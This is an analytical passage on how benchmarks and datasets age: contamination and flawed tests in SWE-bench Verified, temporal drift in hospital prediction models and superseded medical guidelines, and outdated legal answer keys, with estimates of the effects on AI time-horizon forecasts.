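A benchmark that is never updated keeps its errors. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that was meant to be more reliable. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI later examined 138 of these tasks that its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to the tests. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests reject sound solutions, an AI system that solved every task properly would score about 84%, and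 a higher score would require luck or knowledge of the expected answer. The flaws therefore distort the trend once models solve 80% of the tasks, though they hardly matter at 20%.

### Three reasons for a lower score on newer tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of tasks, while LiveCodeBench adds new problems from programming contests and SWE-rebench adds recent tasks from public code repositories. Because the tasks in these two updated benchmarks have dates, researchers can test a model only on those published after its training cutoff.

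Suppose a model solves 60% of the older tasks and 50% of the newer ones. It may have memorised solutions to the older tasks, the newer ones may be harder, or the libraries may have changed since the model was trained. Memorisation would make the time horizon measured on the older tasks too long. Harder tasks would not distort the horizon if they also took people longer and the benchmark's makers measured those times again. Library changes would lower the model's real ability to do current work.

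Results from several models with different training cut-offs can help to separate the causes:

| Cause | Expected pattern in the scores | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised old tasks | Each model drops at its own cut-off date | Rewrite old tasks so that the published solution no longer fits |
| Harder new tasks | All models drop on tasks from the same date, whatever their cut-off | Time people on the old and new tasks |
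| Drift | The drop grows with the time since a model's cut-off and is largest where libraries have changed | Supply current documentation and see whether the gap closes |

Memorisation and drift both hurt a model only on tasks from after its cut-off, so comparing average scores before and after that date cannot distinguish them.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* notes that the original SWE-bench's creators reported that difficulty did not vary with the date developers resolved an issue. This suggests that neither drift nor memorisation had much effect on the models of the time, although an opposite trend in difficulty could in principle have hidden their effects.

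The evidence of memorisation is now much stronger. The Decoder reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised some of the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* cites another test in which models identified file locations for up to 76% of benchmark tasks, compared with up to 53% for material outside the benchmark. The gap suggests memorisation, although the 53% result shows that models can often succeed without having seen the particular task.

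In 32.67% of the successful solutions that researchers read through, the fix was already in the issue's text or comments. This inflates scores even without memorisation, and unlike memorisation, it does not get worse as the benchmark gets older.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much memorisation affects scores by removing tasks that appear contaminated and recalculating the results of the ten leading systems. On SWE-bench Verified, overall scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. Scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but by less than 10% on shorter tasks. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, overall scores fell by up to 55.9%.

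*BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder. If so, memorisation would matter a great deal for time horizons, because it would exaggerate success most on long tasks. But relative falls in success rates are a poor guide to this. A drop from 50% to 40% on long tasks is a relative fall of 20%, and a drop from 85% to 78% on short tasks is a relative fall of only 8%, yet the log-odds fall by similar amounts, 0.41 and 0.47. Memorisation could therefore be raising the log-odds of success by about the same amount at all task lengths. With β at 0.6, removing it would shorten the horizon by roughly 0.7 or 0.8 doublings, which delays a forecast by less than three months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The contaminated tasks may also have been easier than the rest, in which case part of the fall is not due to memorisation.

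Memorisation may increase over time, which would distort an extrapolation. Solutions to a public benchmark spread through code repositories, papers and discussions, so each new model has probably been trained on more of them than the last. If the resulting error rises from zero to 0.7 doublings over a year, it adds 0.7 doublings to that year's apparent progress.

It is difficult to detect whether an individual solution was memorised. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. But a bug with one obvious fix would also produce identical answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark for coding agents, compares successful solutions with the originals line by line. When the task was to write tests, the average overlap in added lines was between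 0.08 and 0.11, where 1 would mean identical sets of lines. The overlap was three to five times higher when the task was to restructure code, but still too low to suggest copying. A model could still remember the idea behind a fix and implement it with different code.

### How laboratories treat SWE-bench Verified now

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Anthropic still used SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.7 but, according to *SWE Atlas*, screened both it and SWE-bench Pro for tasks that showed signs of memorisation and left these out of the headline figures.

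The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the newer benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages and is designed to be harder. A model's lower score on it is therefore not evidence of drift.

SWE-bench Pro is saturating even faster. A later OpenAI post reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With β at 0.6, that gain would amount to 4.3 doublings of the time horizon, about twice as many as a doubling time of 3.6 months would produce. Some of the excess may be due to memorisation, training aimed at this type of task, or a steeper link between task length and success than METR found on its own tasks.

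Coding benchmarks thus seem to stop being useful because models solve or memorise them, well before changes in programming make their tasks obsolete. Researchers who want to follow progress for several years have to combine results from successive benchmarks. To avoid creating a false jump, they need to run some of the same models on both the old and the new tasks, and measure human times in the same way on each.

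## How quickly clinical data become outdated

Models that predict what will happen to hospital patients usually lose accuracy slowly, and some lose almost none in a decade. The largest sudden losses came from changes in how hospitals keep records. There is less evidence about diagnosis, but it suggests that X-ray findings and laboratory measurements go out of date slowly, while guideline-based answers can do so within a year or two in fast-moving fields such as lung cancer.

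*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* divides the causes of dataset shift in medicine into changes in clinical practice, in patient populations and in information systems. A new record system can suddenly make a prediction model much less accurate even if the patients and their care stay the same, so a fall in accuracy is little evidence that medicine itself has changed until the cause is known.

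### A decade of hospital predictions

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation* (2022), a team led by Lin Lawrence Guo trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later groups, up to 2017–2019. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predictions of death, long stays and the need for a ventilator changed less. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010. This compares the model with its own earlier results, so it does not isolate the effect of outdated training data.

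The team also tried training methods designed to find patterns that hold in every period, and others designed to adapt a model using recent records whose outcomes are unknown. Neither was reliably better than ordinary training on all the data from 2008–2016.

A second study, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), covered general hospital admissions at Stanford. It trained simple models on data from 2009–2012 and tested them on every year to 2021. The models predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of a week or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. Accuracy clearly declined for long stays and intensive-care transfers, mostly after 2016. For transfers, AUROC in 2017–2021 was 8.0% below its 2009–2012 level.

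Long stays and transfers depend on bed numbers and hospital discharge policy as well as on how ill the patient is. Death depends much less on policy. Sepsis is somewhere in between, because no single test confirms it and the diagnosis depends partly on which tests doctors order and what they write down. This would explain why the data became outdated at different rates for these outcomes, although neither study tested this.

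The Stanford team also built a larger model that first learned to predict the next day's entries in patients' records. Starting from this model reduced the loss for intensive-care transfers from 8.0% to 3.3%, but increased it for readmissions from 4.4% to 7.3%. More general training seems to slow ageing on some tasks but doesn't reliably prevent it.

### New record systems and new codes

In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. The new software gave every measurement a new identification number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used 21,877 intensive-care stays to test how this affected models that predict death.

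They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. They then repeated the exercise after experts had grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate items counted as heart rate. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003, to any later year:

| Model | Raw measurements | Grouped by clinical meaning |
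|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping removed about four-fifths of the random forest's performance loss. The patients and their treatment were the same in both versions, so most of the loss came from the relabelling. Annual retraining didn't prevent it because the new item numbers hardly appeared in the older data. Only GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records.

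Testing on a random split of the same data would have hidden much of the problem. With raw measurements, the random forest averaged 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years and 0.76 when they tested it on future years. With grouped measurements, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85.

Cancer registry data show the same effect over a longer period. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) simulated training a model at each date in six sources of medical data and using it at every later date. One source was a US cancer registry with cases from 1975 to 2013. The models used it to predict whether patients would survive five years. For lung cancer, accuracy jumped in 1983 and 1988, when the registry introduced new fields for how far a tumour had spread. Many models lost accuracy abruptly around 2003, when the registry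 dropped the 1988 fields.

Models trained only on the latest four years came to depend on the 1988 fields and failed without them. Models also trained on cases from before 1988 could work without those fields, so their performance did not drop. Discarding old records to keep a model current can therefore make it more fragile.

In October 2015, hospitals and insurers across the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) describes a model trained on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. The model's AUROC declined gradually through 2014 and most of 2015, then fell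 quickly between October and December.

The researchers had translated the old codes into new ones with the official conversion tables, but many codes have no exact equivalent. After the switch, some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, appeared about twice as often or more, too large a change in a few months for a chronic disease. The sudden fall almost certainly comes from the change in codes, though the slow decline before October could reflect real changes in patients or care. The codes also define which patients count as having heart failure or stroke, so the switch may have altered the outcomes as well as the inputs.

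Fernández-Narro and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied the same switch in 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital. For each year from 2008 to 2019, they trained a model to predict death and tested it on all twelve years. Models did best on years from the same side of the switch as their training year. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so there was no prior probability shift. The mix of codes changed (covariate shift), and so did the risk of death associated with particular codes (concept drift).

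In this case, concept drift can occur without any change in medicine. If a category called "imaging" starts to include different procedures, the risk of death among patients in that category changes even if every patient's risk stays the same. The timing of the break is slightly uncertain because the hospital's anonymised data give dates only to within about a year. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn that this may make the break look sharper than it was.

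Such failures matter less for a time-horizon forecast than their size suggests. A frozen benchmark keeps its cases in the original format, so a hospital's new software cannot change the scores. A language model that reads the words "heart rate" depends less on item numbers than a random forest does, though it could still misread codes whose meaning has changed.

### Treatment habits

Medical practice changes faster than human biology. New drugs arrive, prices fall and hospitals rewrite their standard orders, but the potassium level that endangers a patient stays the same.

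*Decaying relevance of clinical data towards future decisions in data-driven inpatient clinical order sets* (Chen et al., 2017) describes a system that recommends tests and treatments for newly admitted patients, much as an online shop recommends products. The system predicted doctors' orders in 2013 better when trained on one month of data from 2012 than on twelve months from 2009 (AUROC 0.91 versus 0.88). Using all four years of data helped only if older records counted for less, with their weight halving about every four months.

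A four-month half-life means that a record counts half as much as one four months newer, not that half of medical practice changes every four months. Data from three years earlier are nine half-lives old and get a weight of about 0.2%, yet a model trained only on such data scored just 0.03 lower. Old orders remain informative, but they add little once recent ones are plentiful.

Prescribing for diabetes follows a similar pattern. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* describes a model that predicts which drug a doctor will choose. The model did better with five years of training data than with ten, and the researchers suspect that new drugs explain the difference. One insulin product, introduced in 2020, was prescribed 59 times in the data. It made up 0.23% of a two-year training set but only 0.03% of a ten-year one, because the extra years contained no prescriptions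 for it.

A new disease can make recent data just as important for predicting outcomes. In national US data on 941,140 people hospitalised with COVID-19, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on the latest four months of data always predicted deaths better than models trained on all the pandemic data available at the time. In most of their other datasets, training on the full history worked at least as well once a model had been in use for a while.

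### How much of this concerns diagnosis

Most of these studies are about prognosis, such as predicting death, a long hospital stay or a future illness. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong with the patient now. Predictions of death can also be checked against the patient's record, without an expert answer key. The rates above are therefore only indirect evidence about diagnostic tasks.

Chest X-rays come closer to being a stable domain. Zhou and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to detect 14 findings, including pneumonia, fractures and a collapsed lung, on 376,204 images taken between 2010 and 2018. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over time, as one would expect, since a collapsed lung looked much the same in 2018 as in 2010. However, all the images came from one hospital, and the data gave dates only as three-year ranges, which could hide a brief decline. *Beyond Model Development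 in Healthcare AI*, an overview of earlier reviews, lists new scanners among the causes of declining accuracy, so a hospital that replaced its equipment might see a larger change.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, did not differ significantly between test years for any condition at either hospital, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, did change for sepsis and delirium. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its percentages become wrong.

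Calibration stayed steady for kidney injury, which the researchers identified by applying fixed clinical criteria to each patient's data. Their labels for sepsis and delirium came from hospital discharge codes, and coding habits can change over time, which may explain the difference. However, kidney injury was also far more common, affecting 16% to 23% of patients compared with 1% to 2% for the other two conditions, which makes its calibration easier to measure. None of the changes significantly reduced the models' estimated usefulness for clinical decisions.

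Cancer staging, which classifies how far a tumour has grown and spread, depends on written rules that committees revise. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 staging cases covering 16 types of cancer. For 60% of the cases, the applicable rules had changed in at least three successive revisions. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, got 54.5% of these cases right and 62.6% of the cases whose rules had changed less often.

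Outdated knowledge probably accounts for only part of that gap. Training the model on current guidelines raised its scores to 62.4% and 68.9%, which narrowed the gap only from 8.1 to 6.5 percentage points. Cancers with frequently revised rules may also be harder to stage.

### When the right diagnosis changes

In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Under the new guideline, a patient with repeated readings of 134/84 now had hypertension without any physical change. A 2016 benchmark that asked whether this patient had hypertension would have "no" in its answer key, so from late 2017 it would mark the current American answer wrong. European guidelines kept the threshold at 140/90, so the correct answer depends on the country as well as the date.

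A minority of changes to clinical guidelines concern diagnosis. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 1,709 changed recommendations from successive versions of guidelines. Of these, 177 (10%) were changes to diagnosis, and another 116 altered a threshold, which could apply to either diagnosis or treatment. The largest group was 541 new recommendations, many of which would leave existing answers correct. The study did not count unchanged recommendations, so these figures cannot show whether diagnostic advice is more stable than other advice.

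How quickly an answer key becomes outdated also depends on the disease. MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models on cancer guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. Experts working with Huang and colleagues checked its questions against the latest versions of the guidelines. For the main type of liver cancer, whose guideline changes one to three times a year, 92.2% of the questions still matched. For the main type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year, only 43.8% did. These questions cover treatment as well as diagnosis, so purely diagnostic ones may stay current for longer.

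An outdated key can turn real progress into an apparent decline. The table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B's scores when the researchers trained it on current guidelines, using the question format that worked best overall:

| Questions | State of the answer key | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | 92.2% current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | 43.8% current | 32.7% | 23.2% |
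| SEER-Bench, liver cancer | Current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |

The model improved on all three question sets whose answer keys were current or nearly current. It got worse on MedGUIDE's lung-cancer questions, as did every other version of the model that the researchers had updated.

Outdated answers can distort a measured time horizon slightly or make it unusable. Suppose that 7.8% of a benchmark's answers are outdated, as with the liver-cancer questions, that they are spread evenly over tasks of all lengths, and that an AI system always gives the current answer. The system is then marked correct on only 92.2% of the tasks it gets right. Its measured success reaches 50% where its true success is 0.5/0.922, or 54.2%, a log-odds of 0.17 instead of zero. With β at 0.6, the measured horizon is 0.28 doublings, or 18%, too short. That delays a forecast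 by one month if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or by two months if it doubles every seven.

With the lung-cancer answer key, the same system could never score above 43.8%, so it would have no 50% time horizon, however capable it was.

Maintainers can prevent this by stating the guideline version in each question or by correcting the answer key after every revision. For lung cancer, keeping the key correct requires an expert review every two or three months.

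### Language models and superseded advice

The lung-cancer questions also suggest that leading language models often give outdated answers. Without any extra training, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on them and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%. Only 43.8% of the questions still matched current guidelines, so Gemini must have given the old answer on at least 41% of all the questions, or nearly three-quarters of the outdated ones. This may overstate the problem, because some of those answers may still have been the best of the options offered.

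These models were working from memory, but an AI agent could look up the current guideline, as a doctor might. To test whether models answer correctly when they have the new text, Zeng and colleagues gave 14 language models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for the current recommendation. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but included every relevant part of the revision in only 77.9%.

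The last figure reflects a strict standard, since an answer can leave out a detail and still be safe. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and judged that 144 did not fully reflect the revision. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong. GPT-5, which had extracted the revisions and graded most of the answers, was slightly more lenient than the clinicians on these 300.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice alongside the new text in 5.9% of its answers, most often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it applied to. Explicitly instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%.

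A superseded clinical recommendation is harder to notice than a call to a deleted software function, which produces an error message. The recommendation still reads like sound advice, and its effect on a patient may take months to appear.

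## How quickly legal data become outdated

Most legal rules stay in force for decades, so few answers to legal questions go out of date in any one year. But an answer can become wrong overnight when an amendment takes effect or a higher court overrules a precedent. Models that predict court decisions also become less accurate as their training data age. Using older data lowered macro-F1 by about five points or less in datasets from calmer European settings, but by 13 to 18 points in Ukraine, where the latest test cases date from a full-scale war.

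Most studies of how legal data become outdated are about predicting judgments, so they are indirect evidence about AI systems that do legal research. A prediction model predicts the outcome of a case from its facts, using patterns in past cases, and can become outdated just because people bring different disputes. Legal research means finding the statutes and precedents that apply to a question and working out the answer from them, so the answer changes only when the law does.

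### Judgments in wartime Ukraine

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions to train and test models that predict from the facts of a case whether the court granted the claim, granted it in part or dismissed it. The decisions came from 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026, and the last period begins with the full-scale Russian invasion. Ovcharov trained each model on one period and tested it on the latest tenth of the decisions from each period.

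The models were two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and two versions with extra training on legal text. The table compares the models trained on data from 2008–2013 with those trained on data from 2022–2026. Scores are macro-F1 in points.

| Model | Old model on 2008–2013 cases | Old model on 2022–2026 cases | New model on 2022–2026 cases | Fall from own score | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
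| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

The paper's headline figures are drops of 20.3 points for the Base model and 27.2 for the Large one. About a third of each drop comes from a harder test, since even models trained on wartime decisions scored only about 60 on wartime cases. The remaining 13.4 and 18.1 points are due to the old training data.

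Measuring staleness also contradicts Ovcharov's conclusion that extra legal training makes models hold up better over time. The conclusion rests on the two legal models falling by only 11 or 12 points, but they fell less because they started lower. Compared with up-to-date models of the same design, they had lost 18.4 and 14.2 points, no less than the general models.

For the Base model, training data that ended just before the invasion were almost as outdated as data that ended in 2013. On wartime cases, the model trained on 2014–2021 scored 48.4, barely better than the 46.9 of the one trained on 2008–2013. The Large model's scores rose more evenly, from 41.0 to 51.4 to 59.1.

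Martial law changed court procedure, and Ovcharov thinks dismissals became especially hard to predict because of new wartime grounds for dismissing claims. The make-up of the dataset may also be responsible. Dismissals are 22% of the 2008–2013 decisions but a third of those in the two later periods, where the dataset has equal numbers of each outcome. A model trained on the oldest decisions would therefore predict too few dismissals in the later periods even if the law had stayed the same.

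The exact figures are uncertain for two other reasons. First, the paper gives two sets of scores for models tested on their own period, and they differ by 1 to 3.1 points. With the other set, staleness would be 12.2 points for the Base model and 17.1 for the Large one. Second, simple models that only count words did much better than any version of XLM-R within each period, scoring 86.5 on 2008–2013 and 69.3 on 2022–2026. Their score also fell sharply, by 27.9 points, when the old model was tested on wartime cases. If that fall is measured from 86.5, the old model scored 58.6, which is 10.7 points below an up-to-date one, and most of the fall came from the harder test. Word-count models may have an unfair advantage, though, because they read the whole text, which can include phrases that give away the outcome, while XLM-R reads only the first few hundred words.

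After training on wartime decisions, the two general models scored 69.3 and 68.6 on cases from 2008–2013, slightly better than the same models trained on that period. The larger legal model did worse, scoring 50.6 after wartime training and 54.2 after training on the older cases. Ovcharov attributes the general models' results to new law mostly adding to old law instead of replacing it. Training the general models on the three periods in order raised their wartime scores by 16.5 and 19.0 points without lowering their scores on the oldest cases.

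### Calmer courts and legislatures

Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, made a cleaner comparison on data from the United Kingdom, the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights. They sorted the training documents by date and cut them into an older and a newer half of equal size. They then trained the same type of model on each half and tested both on the same later documents:

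| Task | Macro-F1, older half | Macro-F1, newer half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 72.92 | 73.26 | 0.34 |
| UK legislation, 69 topics | 50.54 | 52.38 | 1.84 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 59.16 | 64.08 | 4.92 |
| EU legislation, 127 topics | 38.35 | 43.69 | 5.34 |
| Human rights cases, articles the court found violated | 47.72 | 52.31 | 4.59 |
| Human rights cases, articles the applicant invoked | 43.77 | 49.11 | 5.34 |

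Training on the newer half gave better scores than training on the older half every time, but the UK differences are well within the spread of the results. Training on both halves gave better scores than training on the newer half alone on all six tasks, so the older documents were still useful.

These differences understate the full effect of outdated training data because the newer half of the data was also out of date. The UK training documents, for example, end in 2002, and the test documents begin in 2009. In the UK and EU tasks, the model only assigns topics to legislation, which is closer to a librarian's work than a lawyer's. Only the human rights tasks involve how a court applies the law.

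*PILOT* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect for the same human rights court. It uses 14,138 cases and scores models by micro-F1, which pools all categories so that common ones count most. BERT, a widely used language model, scored 0.796 on a random split of the cases, but 0.677 when it trained on earlier cases and predicted later ones.

That 11.9-point gap compares a random split with a chronological one, so it doesn't measure staleness. When Santosh and colleagues changed only the age of the training data, micro-F1 on the court's findings differed by 1.7 points.

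The court's workload also changed. Violations of the right to a fair trial appear in 61% of the training cases in *PILOT* but only 36% of the later test cases, while violations of the ban on torture rise from 13% to 28%. A model that has learned to expect fair-trial violations will do worse on the newer cases, although none of the older judgments has become wrong. Taking the date of each case into account improved the performance of the paper's own model by 1.5 points.

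### The citations courts use

Some legal search systems find relevant statutes from the provisions courts cite together. In *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether those patterns last by hiding one of the provisions a decision cites and trying to recover it from the rest. The data were 396 million citations from 101 million Ukrainian decisions, with a separate snapshot for each year from 2007 to 2026. On a fixed set of provisions, the mean reciprocal rank fell by 33%, from 0.43 in 2012 to 0.29 in 2024.

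Criminal procedure stayed at about 0.40, while the Civil Code fell from 0.35 to 0.15. The most frequently cited provisions also stayed predictable, because courts must cite many of them in standard combinations whatever the dispute is about.

Ovcharov concludes that a search system built on these patterns loses meaningful performance within three to four years unless someone updates it, but the experiment does not test this. Each year's score relies on citation patterns from that same year, so the experiment compares S(2012, 2012) with S(2024, 2024), in the earlier notation for scores by training and test year. All of the measured decline comes from the test getting harder, perhaps because courts now hear more varied cases. On 2024 cases, a system with 2012 data might do much worse than a current one, or hardly worse.

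The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Scores were unusually high in 2012, and the fall is 22% when measured from 2010. For ordinary keyword search, the paper reports a 31% decline between 2008 and 2024, but the score rose from 0.022 in 2012 to 0.047 in 2024. The broad structure of the law was more stable. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), which uses the full Ukrainian register, found that the grouping of provisions into fields such as civil and criminal law changed little from one four-year period to the next.

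Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treated past US court decisions as a stock of capital that loses value with age. For each past year, they compared the number of times recent judgments cited that year's decisions with the number of opinions courts had written that year. In most fields of law, precedents lost about 2% to 7% of their value annually. At 5%, a precedent would lose half its value in about 14 years. Civil rights decisions from below the Supreme Court lost about 32% a year, but this estimate comes from a small sample in a field that was growing very fast.

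*The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) found that between a decision's first and twentieth year, citations to it fell by 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the federal courts of appeals. That averages 8% to 10% a year, but much of the loss comes in the first couple of years, according to a review in Jotwell. The pace was nearly the same for constitutional and statutory decisions, and political differences between the old and the current court hardly affected it.

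Courts may stop citing a decision that is still good law. They often prefer a recent case that restates the same rule, and a very clear precedent can prevent the disputes in which it would be cited. Other decisions become less relevant as circumstances change. Landes and Posner give the example of a decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons, which lost much of its relevance when people switched to cars. An AI system that knows only old cases would therefore cite dated authorities, but its conclusions could still be right.

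Outright reversals are much rarer. Keckler (2005), in *The Hazards of Precedent*, traced about 50,000 opinions that the Illinois Supreme Court issued between 1819 and 2005. Only 721, or 1.4%, had ceased to be good law. The risk was unusually high between about 1950 and 1964. The count excludes rulings that a later court narrowed but did not reject.

### How a correct answer becomes wrong

In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban corporations from using their general funds to support political candidates. The Court overruled that decision in 2010, as *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) notes in a set of example questions for language models. If a benchmark had asked whether such a ban was constitutional, its answer would have been correct for 20 years, until the new ruling made it wrong. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks,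 says lawyers must check that a case is still good law whenever they rely on it.

An amendment can have the same effect. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who objects by email to a landlord's notice of termination. Before 1 January 2025 the objection was invalid because the law required a signed document, but an email has been enough since then.

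Amendments usually don't apply to earlier events. In another of their examples, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time limited the auditor's liability to €1 million, and the limit is now €1.5 million for companies of that kind. The company can still recover only €1 million, so the answer to a question that gives the date of the audit doesn't change. When a precedent is overruled, however, courts normally apply the new interpretation to older events that are still in dispute. A frozen benchmark on case law therefore has to specify the date on which a question is asked as well as the date of the events.

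In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured how quickly the answer key to their earlier benchmark became outdated. That benchmark had 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, based on the text in force in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law. One of these was to the section on the minimum age for marriage, which changed when Thailand legalised same-sex marriage.

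Amending a law does not always change the answer to a legal question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues built a new benchmark from questions in court decisions and gave 13 language models either the law in force at the time or today's version. Of the 759 questions whose law had since been amended, 428 involved a change in the rule itself. On those, the models lost 0.45 points out of 10 when given today's text. On the 331 questions where only the wording had changed, their scores did not fall. If the earlier benchmark has a similar mix, about 1.3% of its answers became wrong in two years.

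Ageing at this speed would barely affect a time-horizon forecast. If all of the 2.3% were wrong and an AI system always gave the current answer, the measured horizon would be 0.08 doublings, or 5%, too short. This assumes a β of 0.6, the figure for software. After ten years at this rate, 11.5% of the answer key would be wrong and the horizon would be 0.44 doublings too short. The forecast date for reaching a given horizon would then be about a month and a half too late if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or three months too late if it is seven.

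Over several decades, much more of the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that parliament has since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. A decision counts if even one provision it cites has changed, so the answers have changed in far fewer than half of the decisions.

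The changes are also concentrated in particular fields, so an average of about 1% a year is a poor guide to any single field. In the new benchmark, 69 of the 74 questions on narcotics involve repealed law, compared with one of the 146 on family and succession. The researchers chose cases partly by whether the law had changed, so neither share is typical of its field. A new code can make nearly every answer in a field suspect at once, although it may repeat many of the old rules.

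Few legal benchmarks record enough information to show whether their answers are outdated. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) notes that most assume a fixed governing rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their answers, but only 10 give a full date for every question. None checks whether a model has used the right version of the law. Keeping only questions that match current law is safe but wasteful. When the team did this for an earlier set of Thai tax questions, only 50 were left.

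### What an up-to-date database can fix

Prior and colleagues tested whether access to current law solves the problem. They wrote 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after the models' training data ended, all chosen so that the old law gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion:

| Source of the law | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
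| Model's memory | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| Dated database, searched by similarity of text | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| Dated database, searched by table of contents | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The database held successive versions of each statute, and the software showed the model only the version in force on the date in the question. When the researchers removed this filter, accuracy dropped substantially.

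Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a conclusion can be right by luck. None of the answers from memory had fully correct reasoning, compared with about half of those based on the database. The database thus fixes most of the outdated conclusions but leaves many errors of legal analysis, which would presumably occur even if the law had not changed.

All the questions behind these figures depend on a recent amendment. If only 2% of a benchmark's questions depended on one, a fall from 83.5% to 40% on those questions would lower its overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

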